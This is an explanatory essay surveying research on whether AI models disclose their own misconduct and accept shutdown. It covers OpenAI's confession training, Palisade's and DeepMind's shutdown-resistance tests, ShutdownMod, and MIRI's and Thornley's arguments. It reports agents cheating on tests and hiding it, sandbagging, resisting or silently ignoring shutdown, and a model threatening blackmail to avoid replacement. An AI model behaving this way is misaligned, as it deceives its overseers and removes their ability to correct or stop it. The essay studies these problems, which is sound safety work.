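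Agents that cheat usually know enough to report it honestly, so ignorance does not seem to be the main reason some fail to. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined 467 episodes in which coding agents cheated by following a test that conflicted with the specification. In 97% of them, the agent recognized the conflict in its reasoning. In 34%, it called its own approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating, and in 35% it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. What the agents then told the user varied widely from model to model.

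Giving the model a separate place to tell the truth may not help by itself. *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026) describes a model that was prompted for a structured self-report alongside its answer and wrote both in one go. The self-report repeated the account in the answer. This is a single case study, but it suggests that a confession has to differ from an ordinary report in more than format. OpenAI's method differs in that the model writes the confession after finishing the answer, and training rewards the two separately.

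### How confession training works

OpenAI describes a procedure with four steps:

1. The model answers a request as it would in ordinary training.
2. A system message, which carries instructions from the developer rather than the user, asks for a confession.
3. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that its answer should have satisfied, judges whether the answer satisfied each one, and notes any ambiguities or difficult judgement calls.
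4. A second model, the judge, scores the confession on whether the list is complete, the analysis accurate and the uncertainties covered.

The judge's score affects only the confession. A model that cheated on a test keeps any reward the cheating earned and can earn a further reward for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line where wrongdoers can turn themselves in and still keep the proceeds.

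The separation has to work in both directions. If an admission lowered the reward for the answer, training would discourage admissions, as in the penalty example. If the reward for the confession counted towards the answer, training might favour answers with faults that are easy to confess. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, the researchers also used different training examples for confessions and answers, rewarding confessions in 25% of cases and answers in the rest.

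*Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training, despite its separate reward, adjusts the same weights that produce the answer, so it could in theory make the model worse at its tasks. The paper's alternative puts the honest reporter in a small set of additional weights and switches them off while the model does its tasks. Under confession training, learning to write reassuring answers might also lead a model to write reassuring confessions, although the reward for honesty works against this.

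### When an honest confession pays

Barak and colleagues start from the same odds as the penalty example, 10% for honest work and 50% for an exploit, so training favours the exploit. The model must then tell a judge what it did, and the judge can also make mistakes.

Let *q* be the probability that the judge credits a false denial, and *t* the probability that it credits a true confession. If a credited report earns 1 and any other report earns 0, a denial earns *q* on average and a confession earns *t*. The reward for the exploit is the same in both cases, so confessing earns more whenever *t* > *q*. Even quite a poor judge can meet this condition. For example, a judge that credits half of all false denials needs to credit only slightly more than half of all true confessions.

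The table below shows the average rewards when *q* is 0.5 and *t* is 0.9 (an invented value). It assumes the judge also credits 90% of accurate reports about honest work.

| What the model does | Reward for the answer | Reward for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Works honestly and reports it accurately | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Uses the exploit and admits it | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Uses the exploit and denies it | 0.50 | 0.50 |

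Under confession training, a model earns the most reward by cheating and then admitting it. The training gives it no reason to stop cheating, and OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

Barak and colleagues expect true confessions to meet the condition for two reasons. A model that knowingly cheated can easily write down what it did and point to the evidence, even though it may not have been able to solve the original problem. The judge also has an easier job, because it only has to check one specific claim instead of searching the whole answer for faults. They expect the most egregious misconduct to be the easiest to confess, since it leaves the clearest evidence.

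This argument is persuasive when the misconduct is obvious, but less so when the judge would rarely find it unaided. Suppose the judge notices a subtle kind of misconduct only 1% of the time. A report that omits it then earns credit 99% of the time. An honest account of subtle misconduct may also be hard to follow, and if the judge wrongly rejects 5% of such accounts, honesty earns 0.95 and omission 0.99. Honesty still has the advantage only if *t* exceeds *q*, but *q* is now so close to 1 that *t* can hardly exceed it. A stronger judge or a larger reward for admitting serious faults could restore the advantage of honesty. Without one of these, the incentive to be honest is weakest for the misconduct that developers are least likely to discover by other means.

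The researchers found that models were less likely to confess when they had misunderstood a task than when they had broken a rule intentionally, and the same arithmetic helps to explain why. Suppose a model thinks there is a probability *u* that its answer broke an instruction, and the judge credits true reports 90% of the time, false denials 50% of the time and false admissions 30% of the time. The expected reward is 0.9*u* + 0.3(1 − *u*) for an admission and 0.5*u* + 0.9(1 − *u*) for a claim of compliance, so the admission earns more only if *u* exceeds 0.6. If the judge credited 80% of false denials, *u* would have to exceed about 0.86. For a model that knows it cheated, *u* is well above either threshold, but for a confused model it may be well below. The report's section for uncertainties lets an unsure model mention the problem without claiming to have failed.

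### Training against a judge that counted badly

OpenAI tested the argument by deliberately using a weak judge to score both answers and confessions. The tasks prescribed a word count for each sentence. The judge counted poorly, and the model learned to exploit this with false labels, as in the chef's letter. As training went on, the judge got worse at spotting answers that broke the prescribed word counts.

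The confessions improved over the same period, although the model could have tried to fool the judge in those too. By the end, the model admitted nearly every failure to meet the word counts. Barak and colleagues think admitting the failure was the easier way to earn the reward. A judge that doesn't count the words in every sentence of a letter can still check a report that one particular sentence has the wrong number.

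A model could also reach nearly 100% by learning to confess to wrong word counts every time. That does not seem to have happened, because Barak and colleagues report that the confessions were also accurate in most cases where the model had complied. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from rewarding honesty. A model that practises an exploit may get better at recognizing it, and so at reporting it when asked. Separating the two effects would require a comparison run that trained the answers in the same way but left the confessions unrewarded, and Barak and colleagues describe no such run.

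Still, the result is good evidence against the idea that a model trained to deceive one grader will deceive every grader. The same model learned to mislead a judge in its answers and to tell that judge the truth in its confessions, because training rewarded different behaviour in each.

### How often GPT-5 Thinking confessed

OpenAI tested the trained model on tasks that differed from those in its training and were designed to provoke misconduct, such as scheming, hacking, breaking instructions and making up facts. On average across these evaluations, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases.

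That 4.4% is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so it doesn't mean the model confessed to 95.6% of its misconduct. The model would have left about 9% of its misconduct unconfessed if it had misbehaved in half of all cases, and 22% if it had misbehaved in a fifth of them.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article about the research, gives rates that are easier to interpret. When the model misbehaved, it confessed at least half the time in 11 of 12 evaluations. The article also breaks down the results of five evaluations for hallucination, which is when a model presents invented facts as true:

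| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

By these figures, the model confessed to about 93% of its hallucinations. The four shares add up to only 95.3%, but the confession rate would still be about 84% even if every missing case were an unconfessed hallucination.

More surprisingly, the model admitted to a hallucination in about a fifth of the cases where there was none, and these false confessions made up 22% of all its admissions. In these evaluations, it was much more likely to confess falsely than to leave a hallucination unreported. False confessions may be the better kind of error for a safety team, which can check them but may never learn about an omission. But they make the high confession rate weaker evidence of honesty, because a model can raise that rate by confessing more readily.

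Some models make false confessions without any confession training. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked models about traits that nobody had trained them to have, such as inventing citations or promoting themselves. On four of these traits, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct falsely confessed in 17.5% to 20% of its replies, compared with 0% to 2.5% for two Qwen models. If researchers only count admissions by guilty models, they can mistake a tendency to agree with accusations for candour.

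### What the training changed

After questions about how much the training had contributed, Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after training, using a newer, somewhat improved version of the method. Another model sorted each confession into one of five categories: the confessing model admitted that its bad behaviour had caused it to fail an objective, mentioned the behaviour without calling it a failure, expressed uncertainty about whether it had occurred, left it out, or denied it.

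The training made little difference when the model had behaved well, since even the original model rarely confessed to something it had not done. When the model had misbehaved, the training made it much more likely to admit the failure outright and less likely to write that it was unsure, so much of the improvement was in how clearly it admitted its faults.

This may not be greater honesty. A contractor who used to say that the wiring might not meet the regulations and now says that it doesn't may have become more candid, or may have started checking the wiring. Training that rewards accurate confessions would encourage both changes. The evaluations cannot easily distinguish the two changes, because OpenAI designed the tests to tempt the model into misconduct, not into lying about it afterwards. Testing whether the model confesses honestly would require giving it something to gain from a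 false confession.

The confessions seemed to get worse on one evaluation, which tests for sandbagging. It tells the model that its developers will not deploy it if it scores above 50%, which may lead it to give wrong answers on purpose. After training, fewer confessions fell into the clearest category. The researchers read the apparent failures and found that most were borderline, because the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

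These confessions omit the motive, which Redwood Research expected a penalty on reasoning to suppress first, although there was no such penalty here. Listing the instructions and whether the answer met them tends to reveal what the model did, and a judge can check that against the answer. It is much harder for a judge to check why the model did it. Barak and colleagues' description of these cases as borderline is fair if a confession only has to disclose the wrong answers, but a developer also needs to know that the model wanted to avoid a threshold, because that motive distinguishes sandbagging from incompetence.

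### Confessions compared with chains of thought

A confession can reveal something that the chain of thought leaves out, because the network that writes the confession also has access to the internal activity that produced the answer. OpenAI reports that confessions remained effective even when the model had answered without any chain of thought. That is encouraging if written reasoning becomes shorter or less informative, as it did in GPT-6 Astra. But the result does not show how a model would confess if training had taught it to write reasoning that leaves out its misconduct.

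Barak and colleagues regard confessions and the chain of thought as complementary. They describe the chain of thought as under no pressure except to be useful for the task. That was too optimistic even when they wrote it, because spillover and rewards for brevity can shape the chain of thought. The main advantage of reading the chain of thought is that nobody has to know in advance what to look for. A confession has a fixed structure, so a model may answer every question in it honestly and never mention a problem that the confession's designers had not thought of. A monitor can also read a chain of thought before the model acts, whereas a confession comes afterwards.

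The researchers first gave monitors the confession instead of the chain of thought, or in addition to it, and calculated OpenAI's monitorability score. In many cases, monitors with confessions did worse than monitors with the chain of thought, though confessions sometimes raised the score. The tests were not well suited to confessions, because many of them measure whether a hint or bias influenced an answer. A hint can influence a model without leading it to break any instruction, so an honest model may have nothing to confess. Barak and colleagues suggest reward hacking as a fairer comparison.

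A practical advantage of confessions is that the judge does not need to know in advance whether the model misbehaved, so developers can train confessions on ordinary tasks as well as on tasks designed to tempt the model. Barak and colleagues hope to include them in all of a commercial model's reinforcement learning, which would make it harder for the model to learn that honesty matters only in safety tests. The published results come from a much smaller experiment, which OpenAI calls a proof of concept.

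### Honesty that depends on its reward

Confession training shows that a model can learn to disclose misconduct when disclosure earns a reward and carries no penalty. This is a slightly easier test than the mildest one for a stable disposition, because training actively encourages the behaviour. The model's honesty was also limited to the confession, since OpenAI found that it would admit misconduct there after hiding it in the answer. Someone who deceives customers all day and tells the auditor everything in the evening is useful to the auditor, but we would not normally call her honest. The general honesty training that Wang and colleagues tested is closer to the ordinary idea of honesty, since it aims to change what the model tells everyone.

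A model might also confess honestly because it has learned that the grader rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes an experiment on a late training checkpoint from the line of models that includes o3. The researchers taught one copy of the model that the grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership demanded honesty, and taught another copy the reverse. The copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke an explicit promise in 9% of cases, far less often than the other copy. The same kind of difference appeared in a test that tempted the model to falsify regulatory reports.

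A request for a confession is a very clear sign to a model that someone is grading its honesty. A model that follows the grader's preferences would therefore confess truthfully in training, just as a model that had come to value telling the truth would. The two would behave differently only when they believed that the grader preferred something else or that nobody was grading.

Developers could create such a conflict themselves if they used confessions to identify bad answers and lowered the reward for those answers, because each admission would then reduce the model's total reward. In the example above, honesty earned 0.4 more than denial. With the 0.45 deduction for an admission from the penalty example, cheating and confessing would earn 0.95 in total, while cheating and denying would earn 1.00. ML Safety Newsletter warns that confessions may become less effective if developers use them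 to train away bad behaviour. Repairing the faulty tests that a confession reveals is safer, because it removes the opportunity to cheat without lowering the reward for the attempt in which the model confessed.

No published experiment seems to have trained a model to confess and then penalized its confessions. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that training against admissions made models with implanted behaviours confess to them far less often. Nobody had first rewarded those models for confessing, so the finding does not show whether earlier training to confess would have slowed the decline.

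Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, offer some evidence that such a habit might. They studied tasks on which a model can either give an honest verdict, for instance that a program has a bug, or bluff. Reinforcement learning tends to make the model more honest when *p* × *r*/*b* exceeds roughly 1, where *p* is the model's success rate before the training and *r*/*b* is the ratio of the reward for honesty to the reward for bluffing. If the model succeeds half the time at first, the reward for honesty has to be more than about twice the reward for bluffing. None of their runs above that threshold ended with honesty collapsing. Rewarding honesty too much caused a different problem. When the product was 3, two code models called about half of all correct programs buggy. A model might similarly learn to make false confessions if the reward for admitting misconduct were too high.

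Bottman and Oblomkov then gave a large reward for honesty on a set of logic problems and later reduced it. In three runs, the model stayed at least 67% honest. When they trained the same model at the lower reward from the start, its honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, and after 160 steps it had reached 47% at most. The honesty learned at the higher reward persisted after the reduction, at least for a while, which is closer to a stable disposition than anything in the confession experiments.

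These were verdicts about tasks, though, not admissions of the model's own misconduct. The researchers also reduced the reward for honesty but did not penalize it. On an easier version of the logic problems, they tested models whose honesty had collapsed, using a simple classifier fitted to the model's activations before the training. The classifier could still recover the correct answer from the activations, so the training had changed what the models reported without removing the correct answer from their internal states.

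## How models respond when shutdown interrupts a task

Most studies of disclosure change a model's training and then check what the model still admits. Studies of shutdown acceptance, which means letting someone switch the model off even in the middle of a task, usually change the instructions instead. As a result, researchers know more about how models now react to shutdown than about how easily training could change that reaction.

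### Thirteen models and a list of maths problems

The study Thorstad treats as the most comprehensive is *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), from the AI safety organization Palisade Research. It reports more than 100,000 trials across thirteen models. Each model had to solve a list of simple maths problems, running a command to get the next one. Partway through, the model received a warning that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. Accepting shutdown meant making the request anyway and leaving the list unfinished. A run counted as resistance only if the model answered later problems, so failed attempts to avoid shutdown did not count.

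When the instructions did not mention allowing shutdown, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Thorstad is not surprised, because the models had a task and no reason to think that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. According to Ukranews' *Grok is the most stubborn. AI sabotages shutdown to complete tasks*, eight of the thirteen models tested resisted at least once in 1,000 attempts, while Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3 usually let the shutdown happen.

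An instruction in the user's prompt to allow shutdown nearly eliminated resistance in two of the three models. o3 resisted in 2% of runs and GPT-5 in 0%, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. METR found that instructions about cheating made almost no difference to o3's behavior on one task. At least on the tasks these two groups chose, instructions reduced o3's shutdown resistance much more than its reward hacking.

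Grok 4's results varied most with the instruction:

| Instruction to allow shutdown | Runs in which Grok 4 resisted |
|---|---|
| None | 92.6% |
| In the user's prompt | 72% |
| In the user's prompt, adding that it applies even if it interferes with the task | 67% |
| In the user's prompt, adding that it overrides every other instruction | 2% |
| In the system prompt | 97% |

The 97% rate is the highest in the study for any model explicitly told not to interfere, with a 95% confidence interval of 96% to 98%. Developers generally want models to give the system prompt, which holds the developers' instructions, more weight than what a user writes. Schlatter and colleagues found that models instead consistently obeyed the instruction less when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message, and Grok 4 resisted slightly more often than it did with no instruction at all. Live Science's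 *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* attributes the rise to stricter wording, but Ukranews and News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* attribute it to the system prompt, which fits the pattern in the other models.

### Self-preservation, habit or confusion

One explanation for the resistance is that models may try to preserve themselves, either because they value their own continuation or because they work out that they can't achieve anything once they are off. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who calls surviving "an important instrumental step for many different goals". It also reports that models resisted more often when they were told they would never run again.

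An Anthropic test gives this explanation some support. Unlike the maths task, it involved no list of problems to finish. Claude Opus 4, acting as an assistant at a fictional company, learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. News Ghana reports that it threatened to reveal the affair in about 84% of cases. Anthropic also noted that the model made its threats openly, so here too it resisted shutdown without hiding its intentions.

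Palisade prefers a different explanation, that the resistance is a by-product of reinforcement learning. If training rewards a model for completing tasks and seldom for stopping, the model may learn to put completion ahead of following instructions carefully. A reward for brevity can discourage disclosure in the same incidental way. Some models' outputs did cite a desire to complete the task, although a model's account of its own motives is not always accurate. Palisade says more work is needed to test this explanation.

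The remaining explanation is that the instructions were unclear. The user had asked the model both to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that made finishing impossible, without saying which mattered more. This fits well with Grok 4's drop to 2% when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else. But it doesn't explain the 67% rate when Grok 4 was told to allow shutdown even if it interfered with the task, because that instruction already settles the conflict.

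Habit and confusion are also hard to separate. The experiment on reward-seeking showed that a model from the same line as o3 changed its behaviour according to what it believed a grader rewarded. Given two conflicting instructions, such a model would probably guess that finishing the problems earns the reward, and would stop guessing once the prompt resolved the conflict.

### What clearer instructions did

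In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda describe a similar test on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting the model as compliant only if its next action after the warning was to request the next problem. It failed if it first tried to save its answers or inspected its environment.

By this measure, Gemini complied in only 7% of 1,000 runs when it had no instruction about shutdown. It often tried to submit its answers early, which is much milder than sabotage. Instructing it in advance to comply raised the figure to 84%. The investigators then revised the instruction to say that allowing shutdown took precedence over everything else. They also told the model to keep requesting problems after the warning, because it had sometimes done nothing and treated inaction as accepting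 shutdown. With both changes, compliance rose to 100%.

The model's compliance rate stayed at 100% when it was also told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, also complied in all 500 runs of each version. In a separate test with the original instructions, the shutdown message came only after the model had handed in its answers, and all three models complied every time.

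Gemini's chain of thought was consistent with this. When it failed despite the instruction in advance, it wrote that it needed to complete its task or at least keep its progress. Its chain of thought also often raised the possibility that the warning was part of the puzzle, in 33% of the failures without the instruction and 89% of the failures with it. But the instruction also prevented most failures, so failures of this kind fell from about 31% to 14% of all runs.

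A chain of thought can omit a motive, so these passages do not rule out a wish to survive. The changes in behaviour are better evidence. If self-preservation were driving the resistance, some of it should have returned when the model was threatened with permanent replacement, and the model should also have resisted shutdown after the task. Neither happened. Palisade's warning that a model would never run again increased resistance, but models in that test were already resisting. Perhaps a mild preference for continuing affects the outcome only when the instructions leave the model some discretion. Google DeepMind accepts that such a preference may exist but says this test is too noisy to measure it.

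A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, repeated part of the work with Palisade's code. When the system prompt included an instruction to allow shutdown, o4-mini resisted in about 15% of 100 runs, somewhat less than Palisade's 23.4%. It resisted in none of the runs with Google DeepMind's wording. Zero in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and zero in 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%. Even a 0.3% rate would produce many cases of resistance in a model that people run millions of times a day.

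### Whether the need for exact wording is itself a weakness

Thorstad has four reservations about treating Palisade's results as evidence that dangerous systems would be hard to shut down:

1. The task involved no significant harm, let alone a catastrophe.
2. It was a single study of a single task.
3. The problem lay largely with Grok 4, and the results for the other twelve models could be read as evidence against widespread resistance.
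4. Google DeepMind removed the resistance by making the instructions clearer.

The reservation about harm is fair. A model that continues with arithmetic may have sensibly judged that nothing is at stake, and it might stop if continuing would hurt someone. But it might also have more reason to continue if the task mattered more. The point about Grok 4 is right about the high rates of resistance that remained after an instruction in the user's prompt. Some resistance was more common than that point suggests, though. Ukranews reports that six of the thirteen models resisted at least once even after an explicit command to allow shutdown. Thorstad accepts that some leading models resist in some situations and expects that some future ones will. He denies only that we can conclude much from this about a catastrophe.

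The appeal to clearer instructions drew the most disagreement, much of it in the comments on Google DeepMind's post. One commenter compared the original instruction to telling someone about to start a maths quiz to let go of their pen if anybody tries to take it. Hardly anyone would hide the pen, so the model's behaviour remains strange even if better wording prevents it. One of the investigators replied that an escape room is a better comparison. If a voice there announced that picking up the key would end the game, a player might well assume that the real puzzle was to get the key without ending the game. Gemini's reasoning supports this interpretation for many of its failures.

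Another commenter argued that the instruction's effect shows only that current models prioritize explicit orders over any reasons to stay on. An order about shutdown does not prevent the many other unwelcome actions that could help a model finish its task, and nobody can list them all in a prompt. He doubted that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would have been enough. The investigator agreed, saying that the user's intent was unclear to the model in such a strange situation.

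They disagreed about how much it matters where the goal comes from. The investigator was much less worried about a goal that a user gives in a prompt, because the user can also add a constraint and say that it comes first. A goal from training would persist across conversations, and a sentence in the prompt might not override it. The commenter thought the distinction mattered less, because if a model works out in every new task that staying on is useful, it is about as hard to control as one that always had staying on as a goal.

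The critics are more convincing on whether shutdown acceptance is a stable disposition. Google DeepMind has a good case that these models were not trying to survive. But the same model accepted shutdown in anywhere from 3% to 98% of runs, depending on the wording and position of one instruction, and acceptance that varies this much is fragile whatever the cause. The investigators largely concede this, saying that their wording is not generally robust. They describe the danger as accidents in which an unclear instruction leads to harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

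### Newer models and requests they can check

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of tasks than a single maths task. Its co-authors include Elliott Thornley, who proposed the definition of the shutdown problem that Thorstad discusses. The researchers took recordings of agents partway through a job, inserted a request to stop, and asked the model under test to respond. They used 50 software repair tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, 50 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench 2 benchmark, and 50 recorded sessions with real developers. With six versions of the request, ten points of interruption and seven models, this gave 63,000 tests.

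A request to stop might also come from an attacker, so in the main tests the model could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from a trusted operator. The model failed if it postponed stopping, refused, or carried on with the task. A model can carry on without interfering with anything, so these failure rates can't be compared directly with Palisade's.

The models failed in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. The researchers also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check, and in another set they planted unauthorized requests to stop in the files and data the agent was reading. The results for Terminal-Bench show how much these conditions matter:

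| Model | Failed to stop, no signature check | Failed to stop, signature check available | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 12 of 32 |

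Without a signature check, Anthropic's Fable 5 appeared to be one of the more resistant models, but it also ignored almost every planted request. When it could check who was asking, its failure rate fell to 0.0% on these tasks and 0.1% on SWE-bench, so much of its apparent resistance was probably caution about the source. Gemini 3.1 Pro appeared compliant without the check, but it also stopped for most of the planted requests, so an attacker could easily have halted its work. Clearer instructions may again explain part of the improvement with the check, because the same instructions also named the trusted operator and listed stopping as an available action.

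Doubts about the source don't explain every failure. In the developers' sessions, 60.8% of the failures, or about 0.9% of all responses, came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was genuine. The failures in these sessions include near misses (18.5%), in which the model agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. In about a quarter of the failures, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. When Kimi K3 was asked to stop because its budget was nearly used up, it wrote that it needed to "quickly apply the fix" before the budget ran out.

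Of the six versions of the request, the one saying that the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes produced the fewest failures on all three sets of tasks in the main tests. Google DeepMind had likewise found full compliance once the maths problems were finished. Models seem to stop most readily when they have nothing left to complete, as one would expect if unfinished work keeps them from stopping. On SWE-bench, the failure rate also rose from 0.3% near the start of a job to 1.2% near the end, and models more often claimed that they were nearly finished.

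Without the signature check, 77% of the agents that failed to stop kept working without registering a refusal or a postponement. These agents also failed to disclose what they were doing, which matters because an operator can respond to an agent that says it won't stop yet.

The low rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 may reflect progress since o3 and Grok 4, but the models may also have recognized the tests. It is mildly reassuring that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 had no failures in the developers' sessions, which outside judges found significantly harder to recognize as tests than the benchmark tasks.

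### How training changes a model's stance on shutdown

If Palisade is right about the trained habit, ordinary reinforcement learning already makes models less likely to accept shutdown. A direct test would compare models before and after that training, as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues did for reward hacking. The available experiments instead use supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies.

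de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to treat its own continued operation as worth preserving. The examples were single replies to questions such as "Are you alive?". Some gave the model explicit reasons of its own for continuing, such as the loss of unfinished work and of what it had learned about its users. A second model then played out 36 new situations with the trained model, including replacements, lockouts and shutdowns, and a judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation.

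Training on the examples with the fullest reasons produced the strongest self-preservation in the new situations. In one, the model was running a university help desk, and the user repeatedly asked for a short note about an incident. The model continued to recommend that the university keep it available. The judge gave this 8 out of 10, though the model only argued for itself and did not refuse anything or deceive anyone. The comparison examples left out the model's personal stake but still mentioned practical reasons to keep it running, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of giving reasons. It does show that training on replies about why a model should continue can affect how it responds to unfamiliar shutdowns.

 

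Training can also change how a model responds to shutdown when the data has no visible connection to shutdown. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find datasets of about 150 prompts and replies that read like ordinary training material but induce an unrelated behaviour. Resisting shutdown was one of the eight behaviours they looked for. They tested for it by giving Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, 80 prompts, most of which announced a shutdown, pause or replacement. A judge scored whether each reply accepted the news or argued, bargained or tried to delay.

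In a sample of 64 datasets used in a study with human readers, 67% increased resistance to shutdown. Only eight of the 64 came from the search for datasets that increase resistance, so at least 35 of the others must have increased it as a side effect. The 67% figure does not apply to ordinary training data, because every dataset in the sample came from a search for some unwanted behaviour. Still, resistance seems easy to produce as a side effect, at least in a small model.

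The effect may be less alarming than it sounds. Ye and colleagues think that fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, where the original gave a disclaimer or a stock refusal. If so, the original model's apparent acceptance of shutdown was partly a stock response that the training removed. The tests also measured only what the model said in a single reply. The rates were often modest, and for some datasets the effect did not recur when the researchers trained on them again. Training can have the same kind of unintended effect on honesty in much larger models. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a dataset on business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

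Training on harmless data can also undo a good disposition. De la Fuente and Conmy studied a Qwen3-32B model fine-tuned on a philosophy of impermanence to make it less attached to its own interests. They measured how often it killed someone or copied itself out in staged scenarios. Later training on the model's own answers to generic instructions restored some of the general ability lost in fine-tuning, but the self-interested misconduct began to return. Mixing the same kind of answers into the fine-tuning from the start preserved both the ability and the good behaviour.

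## Whether disclosure is more stable than shutdown acceptance

Soares and colleagues traced resistance to shutdown and deception of overseers to one cause, an agent's incentive to protect its current goal. If they are right, neither fault should be much easier to remove than the other. But the incentive to resist shutdown arises more often. Almost any unfinished task gives an agent some reason to stay on, even if it has done nothing wrong, while concealment helps an agent only if it has something its overseers would object to. This is a reason, though not a decisive one, to expect honesty to be easier to preserve than shutdown acceptance.

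### Why deference is called anti-natural

The forum post *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces a recent argument that shutdown acceptance is hard, taken from the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a system is good at solving problems because it finds ways around obstacles, including ways its designers did not foresee. A programmer who wants to switch it off is one more obstacle to its task. Training for ability therefore strengthens the kind of thinking that gets around programmers, and any exception for shutdown has to withstand that thinking. For this reason, they call corrigibility "anti-natural" and expect that trying to make a system both very capable and very corrigible will probably spoil one property or the other.

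A puzzle from the research institute MIRI illustrates the difficulty. Suppose an AI scores outcomes by how well it has followed instructions, and pressing a button should make it score them by how cleanly it shuts down instead. Until someone presses the button, a press would mean a lower score by the AI's current measure, so the AI has a reason to stop people from pressing it or to delete the code behind it. An obvious fix is a combined score that counts instruction-following if nobody has pressed the button and clean shutdown if somebody has. The AI then has no reason to delete the code, but it has a reason to bring about whichever condition is easier to score well in, for instance by frightening the user into pressing the button.

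Designers might then rescale the two scores so that the AI expects the same from each. Suppose it expects 10 either way, and then a setback lowers what it expects from following instructions to 6. It still expects 10 from shutdown, so it would gain 4 by getting itself switched off. MIRI held workshops on the problem, and nobody found a good solution. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if there were a natural way for a system to accept correction, it would probably have shown up in a model this simple.

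That inference assumes an agent that maximizes a fixed score, and several commenters on the post object that people, animals and language models don't behave that way. One also complains that MIRI's supporters count a model's resistance as confirmation, then dismiss the case as irrelevant to superintelligence if the resistance proves easy to fix. The commenter's examples include Claude 3 Opus, which resisted attempts to change its preferences in tests in 2024, although later work found that equally capable models often did not. A Palisade employee replied that unclear instructions don't explain all the shutdown resistance in Palisade's experiments, and that giving the models harder maths problems had made almost no difference. Experiments on current models can't settle the disagreement, because the claim is mainly about much more capable ones.

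### Thornley's theorem

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that the agent maximizes a score. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause a press. These actions change only the probability of a press. He proves that if the agent meets six conditions and prefers the outcome of staying on, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it prefers the outcome of shutting down, it will reliably try to cause one. In plain words, the conditions are:

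- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on which other options it has.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and judges an action by what it expects to follow.
- It does not care about tampering with the button as such, only about what else happens.
- If two prospects are equally good to it, it doesn't mind how probability is divided between them.
- Its preferences are consistent in order: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
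- It prefers a better chance of the outcome it prefers.

This example uses invented numbers to make the theorem easier to follow. The agent values shutting down at 4. The table gives the expected value of each action if the agent values staying on at 10 and if it values staying on at 2.

| Action | Probability of a press | Staying on is worth 10 | Staying on is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
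| Try to prevent a press | 0.1 | 9.4 | 2.2 |
| Try to cause a press | 0.9 | 4.6 | 3.8 |

A second theorem suggests that useful agents will usually have a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover between 0 and 5 facts in a short run or a long one, and that prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If the agent's preferences are orderly and it can compare any two prospects, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairings of a short run with a long one. Thornley also proves that an agent with even a little patience will sometimes accept slower progress now to influence the button later, and that more patient agents will accept greater losses.

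To be sure that an agent will leave the button alone, developers would have to make it violate at least one condition. The natural candidate is indifference to tampering, which developers could try to remove by training the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts they could ever be confident that this dislike was general and strong enough, because the concept of tampering seems complicated and AI systems' behavior is hard to predict. He is exploring agents that have no preference between runs of different lengths.

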